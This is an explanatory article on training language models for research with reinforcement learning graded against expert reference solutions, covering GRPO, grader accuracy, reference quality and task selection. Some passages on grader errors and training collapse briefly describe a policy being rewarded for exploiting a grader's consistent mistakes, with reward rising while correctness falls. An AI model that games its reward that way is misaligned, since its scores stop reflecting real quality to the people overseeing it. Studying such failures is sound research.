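# Training AI on research by grading its work against expert solutions

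## How grading against an expert solution trains a model

Grading against an expert solution is a method of training language models to do research. Developers give the model a research task that an expert has solved, withhold the solution, and have the model write several attempts. A grader who can see the expert's solution scores each attempt by how close it comes to that solution. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. The grader can be a person, but in the experiments of 2025 and 2026 it is usually another language model, because a training run needs tens of thousands of scores.

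The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model in training is the *policy*. The *grader* is the person or model that scores the policy's output (many papers say "judge" or "verifier"). The grader sees the expert's solution, called the *reference solution*, but the policy does not. The *reward* is the score after any deductions, such as those for excessive length, and training adjusts the policy to increase it.

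### One step of training

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a very simple form of this loop, with 10,335 training tasks drawn from published papers. In each task, the policy, a small model with 4 billion parameters, received summaries of two earlier papers and proposed eight candidates for the main idea of a later paper that built on both. A second model compared each candidate with the later paper's actual idea, which the policy never saw, and scored the similarity from 1 to 10. An update then adjusted the policy's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make candidates like the higher-scoring ones more probable.

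The policy never reads the reference solution. It only receives a score, based on that solution, for its own attempt. In supervised fine-tuning, it would instead train to reproduce the solution word by word.

### Why research needs a grader with the solution in hand

In mathematics and programming, a short program can do the grading. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checks, describes the two usual forms. The program either extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. These checks make mistakes (a string comparison may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers), but they cost little to run and need no human labour.

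Research output rarely allows this. A plan for an experiment has no final answer to extract and compare, and two good plans can have almost no sentences in common. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call such tasks "fuzzy" and count alignment research among them. They trained a model to write alignment experiment plans using a grader that had no reference solution.

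Running every proposed experiment and rewarding the result instead would take far too long at the scale of a training run if people had to run them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one research idea each, which took them 103 hours on average. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) collected 6,872 machine learning research goals and had the model they were training write eight plans per goal. One pass through those goals yields about 55,000 plans, which would take about 5.7 million hours to carry out at 103 hours each.

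When research consists of code, machines can run the experiments. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns the result. They applied it to two machine learning problems with a measurable outcome, and on one of them more than 90% of the ideas from two Claude models ran successfully. This takes a lot of hardware. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning on the same two problems, reports that each batch of ideas ran in parallel on 256 graphics processors for one problem and 1,024 for the other. Training improved the average idea but not the best ones, because the policy converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement. Much research is also not code. Goel and colleagues give the example of medicine, where nobody can build a faithful simulator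 and trial and error raises ethical problems.

The study with 43 researchers gives some reason to doubt that a grader could estimate how well a plan would work just by reading it. Expert reviewers scored the ideas before anyone carried them out, and reviewers from a similar pool scored the finished projects. For expected effectiveness, the AI-written ideas scored 6.0 out of 10 before execution and 4.1 after, while the human ideas stayed at about 4.8. So the first reviewers had been too generous to the AI-written ideas, which are the kind of text that a policy produces.

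A reference solution helps here because an expert has already done the work. If the expert ran the experiment and it succeeded, that result is evidence for any attempt that proposes the same thing, and the experiment doesn't have to be run again. The result doesn't show whether a different proposal would work.

### Why grading is easier than solving

The grader has an easier task than the policy because it is given the answer and only has to recognize it in someone else's words, while the policy has to find it among everything that might be true. Goel and colleagues call the grader's extra material privileged information. Their experiment depends on it because their grader is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, which could write plans no better than the starting policy's. When this copy was given material from the original paper that was hidden from the policy, including a checklist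 of what a good plan needs, its scores were good enough to train a policy whose plans machine learning experts preferred to the starting model's in 70% of comparisons.

A more general argument for this comes from Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), who asked in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why reinforcement learning tends to beat direct imitation, even though passing the data through a reward can only lose information. The explanation they found most support for applies when good outputs are easier to recognize than to produce. A developer can then get a decent grader relatively easily, and reinforcement learning limits the policy's search to outputs that such a grader would accept.

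*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing a reference answer improves grading, using 11 models as graders. Each grader chose the better of two responses to an instruction. Its choice matched that of human annotators 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% with one. Weak graders gained most. The weakest, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, went from 61.2% to 69.6%, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model went only from 85.6% to 85.9%. The graders also agreed with one another more often when they had a reference. The instructions were mostly everyday ones, and a stronger model had written the references, so the size of the gain may not carry over to research. The gain also depended on the grader's prompt, since older prompts that included a reference but gave little guidance on using it reached only 74 to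 75%.

Goel and colleagues found a smaller benefit from the reference solution when grading research plans. In a side experiment with a 4-billion-parameter policy, training raised the share of checklist items that the plans satisfied from 12.0% to 21.7%, as judged by a stronger model. When the grader had the checklist but not the reference solution, the share rose to 20.0%. This comparison probably understates how much a solution helps a grader that has nothing else, because the checklist came from the same paper as the solution and still gave the grader most of the relevant information.

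### From scores to an update

The eight scores in *GIANTS* became an update through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm for mathematical problems, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made it popular. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. Write $s_i$ for the score of attempt $i$, $\mu$ for the mean score of its group and $\sigma$ for the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The *advantage* of attempt $i$ is then

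$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable and a negative one less probable. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt gets the same advantage, so the clumsy sentences in a good attempt also become more probable.

Subtracting the mean adjusts for the task's difficulty, so a score of 0.4 counts as good if the other attempts get 0 and bad if they get 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups on one scale, but it also lets a trivial difference between attempts produce a full-sized update. Scores of 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and 0 give exactly the same advantages as scores ten times as large. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division. They also point out that a group in which every attempt has the same score produces no update, and that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

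### An invented example

Suppose a classifier that detects a disease in medical images works well at the hospital that developed it but fails at a new one, and the task is to find out why. The expert's solution is that the classifier learned to recognize the scanner. Most of the sick patients in the training data were scanned on one machine, so the classifier treated traces of that machine in the image as a sign of disease. The expert tests this by rebalancing the data so that the proportion of sick patients is the same for every scanner, and retraining the classifier.

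The policy receives only the task and writes four attempts. The grader compares each with the expert's solution and scores it between 0 and 1.

| Attempt | What it proposes | Score | Score − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The classifier picks up the signature of the imaging device instead of the disease; even out the devices among sick and healthy cases and retrain | 0.8 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
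| B | Talks of scanners and rebalancing, but concludes that the new hospital's scanner takes poor images and needs replacing | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Image the same patients on both hospitals' machines and see whether the classifier's verdict changes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | The data probably differ between the hospitals, and more analysis would help | 0 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

The mean is 0.4. The squared differences from it are 0.16, 0, 0 and 0.16, which average 0.08, and the square root of 0.08 is about 0.28. Dividing 0.4 by 0.28 gives 1.4.

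These results are desirable for A and D. A gets credit despite using hardly any of the expert's words, and the policy becomes less likely to write empty answers like D. The result for C is a problem. C is a sound test, arguably a cleaner one than the expert's, because the patient stays the same and only the machine changes. Yet it gets the same score as B, which uses the right vocabulary but reaches the wrong conclusion. Because C's advantage is zero, it doesn't make the policy more likely to propose such tests.

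An attempt's advantage can fall as the policy improves, even if its score stays the same. Suppose the policy has learned to write answers like A most of the time, and a later group contains three of them and one C. The scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and the mean is 0.7. C's advantage is now −1.7, and the update pushes the policy away from it.

This follows from grading answers to an open question against a single solution. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that the real paper's idea is "just one of many possible subsequent ideas" and use it as a measurable stand-in. *PaperGym* (2026) reports a related problem in a different kind of training, in which a teacher model with access to hidden material guides the model being trained. A teacher that saw a checklist produced better research plans than one that saw the reference answer, and adding the answer to the checklist lowered the score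 for experimental design from 10.45 to 9.17. The paper's explanation is that a reference answer fixes one particular solution and so narrows what the teacher can treat as valid.

A developer can instruct the grader to accept alternatives, as the grading prompt in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) does for valid derivations that differ from the reference. If the hospital grader followed such an instruction and gave C a score of 0.8, the advantages would be +0.9 for A and C, −0.3 for B and −1.5 for D, which is far better. But the instruction is easier to follow in physics, where the grader can check that a different derivation reaches the known final answer. C's test has no result until somebody runs it. To score C fairly, the grader has to work out for itself whether the test is sound, and the reference solution does little to help with that.

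### Tasks, similarity measure and grader

GRPO uses the same arithmetic for every subject. What the policy learns depends on the tasks, the similarity measure (the rule that turns a comparison of two texts into a number) and the grader that applies it, all of which developers choose.

The tasks must be within the policy's reach, because a reward can only select among attempts the policy makes. If none of the four attempts had mentioned scanners or proposed a sound test, all of them might have scored 0, and the expert's insight would have had no effect on the policy. Some early evidence suggests this limit is real. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning made the correct answer more likely to win a majority vote among many samples, but no more likely to appear among them at all. That result came from a 7-billion-parameter model on school and competition mathematics, and larger models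 trained for longer may behave differently.

The similarity measure produced the tie between B and C. A cruder measure that counted shared words would have ranked B above A.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that a grader's error on a few training questions can spread to many new ones. The researchers trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with different graders supplying the reward. One strict grader, which had no answer key, rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about capitals of former states among 750 training questions. The model trained with it then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known when asked about them in new questions. It still had the knowledge, because it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". A grader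 of the same size that could see the reference answers did not have this effect.

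## Deciding whether to imitate the expert, grade against the expert, or do neither

A developer who has expert solutions to research tasks can use them to grade the policy's attempts, but there are two alternatives. The developer can train the policy to imitate the solutions through supervised fine-tuning, which requires no grader. Or the grader can judge each attempt on its merits without an expert solution, so this method also works on problems that nobody has solved yet.

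### A comparison on medical questions

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried all three options on the same data in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote rubrics (checklists of what a good reply should contain). They held back 1,000 conversations for testing and used about 3,500 of the others to train a 7-billion-parameter policy in six ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on expert answers. The other five used GRPO with 16 attempts per conversation and GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and differed in the information given to the grader.

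| Training method | Expert material | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | The answer, as a text to reproduce | 20.4% |
| Direct rating from 1 to 10 | None | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against the reference answer | The answer, shown to the grader | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference | None | 32.0% |
| Rubric that humans wrote | The humans' own knowledge | 34.8% |
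| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference | The answer, turned into a checklist | 35.9% |

The two plain ratings give the cleanest comparison because they use the same scale and grader. Showing the grader the reference answer raised the policy's score by 7.8 points. Copying the expert gave the lowest score, but the comparison omits the policy's score before training, so we can't tell whether copying helped a little or did harm.

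Some of the other differences are harder to interpret. The test is graded with rubrics, which favours policies trained on rubrics, and in the paper's main experiments GPT-4o-mini graded both the training attempts and the test answers. Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric method significantly surpasses rating against the reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. They also report two scores, 35.9% and 37.2%, for rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from the references, so a gap of about a point probably means little.

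The rubric written without any expert material did as well as the rating against the expert answer, which is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to grade against experts. When the stronger GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, again without references, the policy reached 34.2%. Much of the benefit seems to come from making the grader check specific points instead of giving a single overall impression. But medicine may be a favourable case, because a large model already has much of the knowledge that a good reply should contain. In research, the model writing the rubric often lacks the solution.

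### What copying did to research plans and insights

Goel and colleagues' research-plan experiment makes the same three-way comparison for the 4-billion-parameter policy. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions cut the share of checklist items its plans satisfied from 12.0% to 3.4%. Reinforcement learning raised the share to 20.9% when the 30-billion-parameter grader had only general guidelines, such as whether a plan is specific and well justified, and to 29.7% when the grader also had the checklist from the original paper.

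The last policy, trained with paper-specific checklists, had an advantage because the test used the same kind of checklist. As a check, Goel and colleagues had stronger models compare whole plans using the instructions they had written for human experts. These models preferred the last policy's plans to those of the policy trained on general guidelines alone in 63.4% of comparisons, and to those of the copying policy in 97.7%. Grading against the paper made the plans more complete but also more complicated, and the models favoured them on feasibility over the general-guidelines policy's plans in only 16.2% of comparisons.

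Copying failed despite careful tuning. The researchers tried four learning rates and four batch sizes and kept the version that best predicted reference solutions it had not trained on. Training went well by that measure, but when they read the plans, they found the policy had picked up the style of the references, down to the same first word, and had begun to miss requirements stated in the task.

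The references were part of the problem. They were summaries by another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rather than the experts' own words. The summaries left out important details and scored only 24.1% on the checklists. But that is twice the policy's score before training, so a policy that learned to write plans as good as its references would have doubled its score. Poor references alone therefore can't explain the fall to 3.4%.

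Copying did no such damage in He-Yueya and colleagues' insight-prediction task. On their 10-point scale of similarity to the real paper's idea, the starting model averaged 4.75 and the fine-tuned model 5.01. When the model was also trained to reproduce a stronger model's reasoning from the two earlier papers to the insight, it averaged 5.05. Reinforcement learning on the similarity score reached 5.97.

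Differences between the two tasks may explain this. An insight briefly states one idea, so a larger share of its text is content than in a plan, which runs to hundreds of words and has to meet a list of conditions. The insight test also measured closeness to the kind of text the policy had learned to copy, while the plan test counted the requirements a plan met.

### Why copying and scoring can diverge

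Supervised fine-tuning makes the reference text more probable. For a task $x$ and a reference solution with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it minimizes the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which is low when the policy gives each token a high probability, given the task and the tokens before it. In Goel and colleagues' run, the loss on unseen references fell from 1.984 to 1.127. Since $e^{-1.984}$ is about 0.14 and $e^{-1.127}$ about 0.32, the policy's typical probability for the next token rose from 14% to 32%.

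Every token has the same weight in this sum. A research plan contains a few decisions that determine whether it would work, surrounded by headings, transitions and stock phrases. The stock phrases are easy to learn because they recur across references, while the decisions differ each time. A policy can therefore lower its loss substantially without making better decisions. A grader that compares ideas can ignore the phrasing and base most of the score on the decisions.

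The formula also conditions each token on the reference's earlier tokens. When the policy writes a plan itself, it has to continue from its own earlier choices, including bad ones, and supervised fine-tuning gives it no practice at that. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the whole attempt, and the score applies to what it wrote.

An expert's solution may also contain facts the policy cannot know. In the hospital example, the expert learned about the scanners by looking at the data, but the policy sees only a description of the problem. Training it to reproduce the expert's text teaches it to assert such facts without having looked. A grader could instead give full credit to an attempt that proposes checking whether the scanners differ. He-Yueya and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which is that an insight is hard to copy when the policy assigns it a very low probability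 or is too small to capture how such insights arise.

Copying has one advantage over scoring because it can introduce an approach the policy would never try by itself. This is a reason to copy first and then score, as Shi and colleagues did in the training half of their study of reference answers. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers that DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, had written to 60,000 everyday instructions. The fine-tuned model then wrote five new answers to each instruction and graded them itself by comparing them in pairs. A further round of training favoured the best of the five over the worst.

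Their main test was AlpacaEval, where a strong model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Copying alone raised the score from 25.0 to 53.9. Adding a grading stage then raised it to 67.5 without a reference or 73.1 with one. A second policy, based on Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern, scoring 48.8 after copying, 65.1 after grading without references and 70.0 after grading with them. Most of the gain from the second stage came from grading itself, and the reference added about five points. The reference helped most in coding and mathematics. It helped the Qwen policy less on creative tasks, so references may also help less in research, where answers are open-ended too.

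Copying depended heavily on the quality of the references. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote them, copying raised the Llama model's score only from 25.0 to 28.7. Reference-guided grading still beat grading without a reference, by just 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but by 16.6 on a second test, Arena-Hard. With the better references, replacing the grader with a count of shared words and word pairs gave 56.4, barely more than copying alone. Without any reference, a grader that other researchers had trained on preference data gave 73.9, as good a result as reference-guided grading. A good reference can apparently replace a specially trained grader, and perhaps vice versa.

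### How well graders judge research ideas without a solution

Everyday instructions are fairly easy to judge, but Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *IDEAREWARD* that research ideas are much harder. The largest part of their benchmark, IdeaRewardBench, comes from papers submitted to three machine learning conferences, NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026. A language model reduced each paper to an anonymous card with a title, research question, motivation, method and experiment plan. The papers form 1,580 pairs, each with one accepted and one rejected paper from the same research area whose average reviewer scores differ by at least half a point. The grader has to pick the accepted paper.

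The best of 23 existing graders, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a simple reviewing prompt, was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. GPT-5.5 was right 58.0% of the time. Eight general-purpose reward models, which are trained to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, scored between 48.4% and 51.9%. Systems built to evaluate research ideas, some with access to a literature search, did no better than the Qwen model.

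Acceptance is an imperfect label for an idea because it also depends on how well the researchers carried out the idea and wrote it up. In a check of 200 cases, the labels based on papers matched human judgements of the ideas 84.5% of the time. Even a grader with human judgement would therefore fall well short of 100%, but the gap between 62.8% and 84.5% is still large.

A noisy grader can still be useful for training. Goel and colleagues argue that scores only need to point in the right direction, and random errors partly cancel out over thousands of updates. But Xin and colleagues found several consistent errors, which do not cancel out. When general reward models compared a human idea with an AI-written one in 50 pairs, they agreed with human experts in only 8% to 41% of cases, which Xin and colleagues attribute to a bias towards AI-written text. Nearly all the existing graders they tested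 were also weak at judging feasibility.

They were also poor at recognizing old ideas. Given 50 ideas from published papers, the four systems in this test rated between 42% and 100% of them as novel. The system that rated all 50 as novel did so even though it had retrieved the original paper in 80% of cases. Training with such graders would reward a policy for exploiting these errors.

Most graders could still separate the worst submissions from ordinary rejected ones, and had trouble mainly with finer differences among better ideas. Direct judgement may therefore be good enough early in training, when many attempts are plainly bad. The benchmark also doesn't test graders who have an expert's solution, so it doesn't measure how much one would help with these pairs.

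### Training a grader on reviews and citations

One could object that these graders had not been trained for this task. Xin and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on 19,670 pairs of ideas, using older conference reviews, citation counts and artificially constructed comparisons. Such a model assigns each idea $I$ a number $r(I)$, and training fits these numbers so that the probability that idea $I_1$ is better than $I_2$ is $\sigma(r(I_1) - r(I_2))$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. The better model reached 67.8% accuracy on pairs sorted by peer review and 72.4% on pairs sorted by citations, where the best existing grader reached 60.6%.

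That is a real improvement from a small model, but the reward model is still wrong on about a third of the peer-review pairs. The researchers also used it only to select ideas, not to train a policy. Selection is a milder test than training because the ideas don't change in response to the grader. The reward model and GPT-5.5 each chose one of seven ideas on each of 60 topics. Human experts preferred the reward model's choice in 63.3% of the cases that were not ties, but the difference was not statistically significant.

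Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, replaces the expert's solution with citations, which reflect the research community's later reaction to published work.

SciJudge is a grader trained to predict, from titles and abstracts, which of two papers had more citations, with a reward for each correct prediction. The 720,341 pairs came from a set of 2.1 million papers. Both papers in a pair were from the same subfield and a similar date, but one had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the lower count was at most 70% of the higher. The 30-billion-parameter version of SciJudge was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. A prediction counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two papers was reversed.

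In the last step, a policy read a recent paper and proposed several follow-up ideas, and a smaller version of SciJudge compared every idea with every other. The reward for idea $i$ in a group of $G$ was its share of wins,

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise. GRPO then used these rewards as it would any other scores. A panel of three large models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter policy's ideas to the original's for 81.5% of papers. When the researchers repeated the training with the same small grader before it had learned anything about citations, the figure was 73.0%. Learning from citations therefore helped, but an untrained grader comparing ideas in pairs already produced most of the preference. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the panel's verdict shows only that other models found them more promising.

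SciJudge's results also depend heavily on how far apart the two papers are. Tong and colleagues report that it picked the paper with better reviews in 88.5% of ICLR pairs, even though it had trained only on citations. It scored 51.6% on IdeaRewardBench's peer-review pairs, about the same as guessing. Tong and colleagues drew their pairs from the top and bottom tenth of submissions, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a 10-point scale, while Xin and colleagues accepted gaps of half a point. IdeaRewardBench's cards also look different from the abstracts SciJudge trained on. SciJudge did better on pairs ranked by citations, where its 60.6% was the highest score of the existing graders. A policy's attempts at the same task are likely to resemble each other, so the harder benchmark is probably the better guide to how a grader would perform in training.

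SciJudge, a citation predictor, also identified the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of pairs. Tong and colleagues count this as evidence that its judgement carries over to other measures, but we would also expect this result if the model had learned what attracts attention. Their controls make the crudest explanations less likely, since SciJudge kept an advantage of 8 to 12 points over the untrained model when both papers had the same author or closely matched topics. Citations still measure uptake, however, and a sound but unfashionable idea would receive few.

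### When each option fits

Copying expert solutions makes sense when the policy almost never produces an attempt worth rewarding. The solutions should be complete, in the form the developer wants, and possible to work out from the information the policy is given. Summaries written by a mediocre model are poor material to copy. On the evidence so far, copying works better as the first stage of training than as the whole of it. A falling loss is not evidence that copying has worked, so the developer has to grade the content of sample outputs before and after.

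Grading against the expert suits tasks where a good attempt must agree with the expert on something specific, such as the cause of a failure or the mechanism behind a result. The policy should already get partway to a solution in some of its attempts. The case for this method is strongest when the grader has little knowledge of the subject or could not have predicted a finding in the expert's solution. It is weaker when many approaches would succeed, as in the hospital example.

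Direct judgement is the only choice for unsolved problems, and a reasonable one when good answers vary widely and the differences between attempts are large. In that case, grading with a checklist for each task is probably better than giving a single overall rating, even if no expert contributed to the checklist. If the developer has thousands of past reviews in the same field, training a reward model is worth the effort. Predicted citations suit a developer who wants ideas that other researchers will take up and has another way to check whether those ideas are true.

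These conditions can be hard to assess in advance, but a small trial costs little compared with a training run. The developer can ask experts to rank about a hundred pairs of the policy's attempts, then have the grader rank the same pairs with and without the expert solution. If the solution doesn't bring the grader's rankings closer to the experts', there is little reason to grade against it.

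## Choosing research tasks and obtaining expert solutions

Every task needs a problem for the policy and a solution for the grader. Most experiments on research tasks so far took both from published papers, in which experts had already done the work. A developer can also pay experts to write new tasks, or have a model merge several of the policy's own attempts into a reference solution.

The main advantage of using papers is their low cost. If each task took 103 hours, the average for one idea in the study with 43 researchers, solving 6,872 tasks from scratch would take about 700,000 hours. That would cost about $18 million at $25 an hour, the rate Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) paid PhD-level annotators to check a dataset in *ResearchQA*. A developer who starts from papers pays only for the model calls that turn them into tasks.

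### How ResearchPlanGen turns a paper into a task

Goel and colleagues built their dataset, ResearchPlanGen, from three collections of papers. The 6,872 machine learning goals used for training come from papers accepted at two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Another 6,573 come from papers posted in 2024 on arXiv, where papers need not be peer reviewed. These papers were drawn equally from eight subjects ranging from physics to economics. The medical goals come from peer-reviewed papers released after March 2023.

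Language models do all the work, in four steps:

1. Llama 4 Maverick reads the paper and describes up to three insights, which the instructions define as ways of reasoning or solving the problem that the model had not encountered before.
2. For each insight, the model writes a research goal. The goal describes the situation the researchers faced before they had the insight, including their constraints. The model also lists 15 features that a valid plan must have, leaving out trivial details and numerical results that nobody could predict.
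3. With the paper and the list in view, the model writes a reference solution.
4. Claude 4 Sonnet cuts the list to a rubric of 10 items, checks the goal and the items against quality criteria, and grades the reference solution with the rubric. The candidate with the highest average score becomes the paper's only task.

One of the resulting goals is to create a framework that rewrites the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. About half of its rubric repeats requirements from the goal, such as full automation. The other half adds requirements that the goal doesn't include, such as a rule for when to stop rewriting.

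The machine learning experts who compared plans for 100 of these goals also rated the rubrics, and they considered 84% of the items necessary for a good plan. They didn't need to know the original paper, so their ratings show that the items are sensible but not that they match what the researchers did.

### How GIANTSBench turns three papers into a task

He-Yueya and colleagues built GIANTSBench, the dataset behind their insight-prediction experiment, from 17,839 papers with at least two citations each. For each paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified two earlier papers whose ideas the paper combines and explained why the combination matters. The same model summarized these "parent" papers for the policy to read. Gemini 3 Pro then rewrote the explanation as the reference solution, a standalone statement that doesn't mention the later paper.

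Their example is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. One parent paper shows that deep neural networks can predict promising actions, and the other shows that a program can improve its decisions by playing against itself. The reference solution is to use networks to predict strong moves and evaluate positions, then improve the networks through self-play.

He-Yueya and colleagues describe the reference as the later paper's primary contribution, but they told Gemini in the prompt that it "does not need to be the main insight" and could be a technique or design choice. Some references may therefore describe minor parts of a paper. The policy also receives the two right parents, which a researcher would have had to find in the whole literature. He-Yueya and colleagues left out this search to isolate the step of combining ideas, so a policy doesn't learn what to read from their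 training.

### What the processed text leaves out

In both datasets, the "expert" solution is a language model's account of what the experts did. A paper is already a tidy version of the research, usually without the failed attempts, and the model shortens it further. This is why ResearchPlanGen's reference solutions did so poorly on rubrics taken from the same papers. The GIANTSBench references went through two models, and the first had to infer which earlier papers mattered most. He-Yueya and colleagues point out that citations don't always reflect influence and researchers may not cite work that influenced them.

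Such errors matter more than a grader's occasional random mistakes because a wrong reference distorts the score of every attempt at the task, not just one. In ResearchPlanGen, rubrics limit the damage because the model that wrote them had access to the whole paper. GIANTSBench lacks this protection because its similarity score depends entirely on the rewritten statement.

### Commissioned tasks

Experts commissioned to write tasks can state exactly what a correct answer must contain, and the answer need not be anywhere on the internet. But this takes a lot of labour. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts spent 225 hours just comparing two plans for each of 100 goals, with three experts per goal.

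In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained an Nvidia model separately on each of five commissioned datasets. Both work for Surge AI, which supplied the datasets, so they have an interest in good results. The tasks cover skills that research requires, such as programming, reading charts and answering questions about long documents, but not research itself. *Thomson* (2026) is closer to research, as it describes training a model to write long research reports using quality-checked questions and rubrics by subject experts.

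Paying experts doesn't guarantee correct references. Mehta and Chen had AI agents audit the rubrics of GDP.pdf, their company's own 100-task test of document reasoning. The agents judged 49 criteria to be broken and regraded another 27 with a clearer instruction. Training had raised the score by 13.8 points under the published rubrics and 18.6 points under the corrected ones, so the errors had hidden about a quarter of the improvement. Bad criteria in a test set like this one only distort a measurement, but in a training set they would also teach the policy the wrong behavior.

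### References synthesized from the policy's own attempts

In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) used no expert solutions. For each question, the policy wrote eight attempts, as it would in ordinary GRPO training. A frozen copy of the starting policy read the attempts, but not the question, and merged them into one answer. It then wrote a rubric of five or more yes-or-no criteria from this answer. GPT-4o checked each attempt against the criteria, and the attempt's reward was the share of criteria it met.

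Merging takes about as much compute as writing a ninth attempt. Checking eight attempts against five criteria takes another 40 short calls to the grader, but a rubric from an expert would require those too.

The method can work because attempts tend to differ where the policy is uncertain. One attempt may contain a correct step and another the right conclusion. In a test on 500 competition mathematics problems, the merged answer differed from the most common answer on 5% to 7% of problems, and it was right in more than 80% of those cases. On about 1% of problems, it was right even though all eight attempts were wrong. In one such case, every attempt contained calculation errors, but the merged answer kept the correct steps and avoided the errors.

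On health conversations from HealthBench, Jayalath and colleagues compared their synthesized references with rubrics written by physicians:

| Policy | Before training | Trained with synthesized references | Trained with physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 35% | 43% | 39% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 38% | 40% |

The physicians' rubrics had no clear advantage for any of the three policies. That is impressive for a method without experts, but these policies had already learned a lot about health. A merged answer can only contain what the policy has already learned or can work out from its attempts. In the hospital example, if no attempt mentioned scanners, the reference almost certainly wouldn't either, and the policy would be rewarded for naming the same wrong cause as a reference built from its own attempts.

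The method also becomes less useful as training continues, because the attempts grow more alike and leave less disagreement to resolve. By the end of Jayalath and colleagues' runs, merging the trained policy's attempts gave answers hardly better than the attempts themselves.

Training can collapse when the policy's own most common answer serves as the reference. In experiments reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, this method often helped on small sets of problems but eventually led to collapse in larger runs. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. In another study they review, correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse. The researchers had to choose those problems carefully, since a random 20% didn't help. A developer with a small budget for experts could therefore spend it on selected tasks and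 use synthetic solutions for the rest. However, these results come from mathematics, and nobody knows yet whether they hold for research plans.

### How often reference solutions are wrong

Most figures on wrong references come from mathematics and programming, where errors are relatively easy to find. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that deliberately built wrong labels from model answers that had been marked incorrect. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually correct, because the official answer was incomplete or the program that compared the two had failed. In a sample of tasks on turning questions into database queries, 62% had annotation errors. In HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on the steps of mathematical solutions.

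Reinforcement learning tolerates some of these errors. When the wrong references matched the model's own typical mistakes, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the references wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Adjusting the training algorithm to correct for the errors failed even when it used the true error rates, and the only remedy that worked was to check the references again.

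Reference solutions to research tasks are harder to check than numerical answers or programs, so they probably contain errors at least as often. Before training, a developer could have experts compare about fifty references with the original papers. The developer could also check tasks where the policy's attempts agree with one another but score badly, since the reference may be wrong.

### Tasks that teach nothing

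A correct reference is useless for training if every attempt at the task gets the same score, because GRPO then makes no update. If the grader only passes or fails an attempt and the policy passes with probability $p$, then the chance that all eight attempts get the same verdict is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

This probability is below 1% when the policy passes half the time. It rises to 43% when the policy passes one time in ten and to 92% when it passes one time in a hundred. Very easy tasks are as wasteful as very hard ones, because the formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$. Larger groups lower the probability. With 16 attempts, the 43% falls to 19%.

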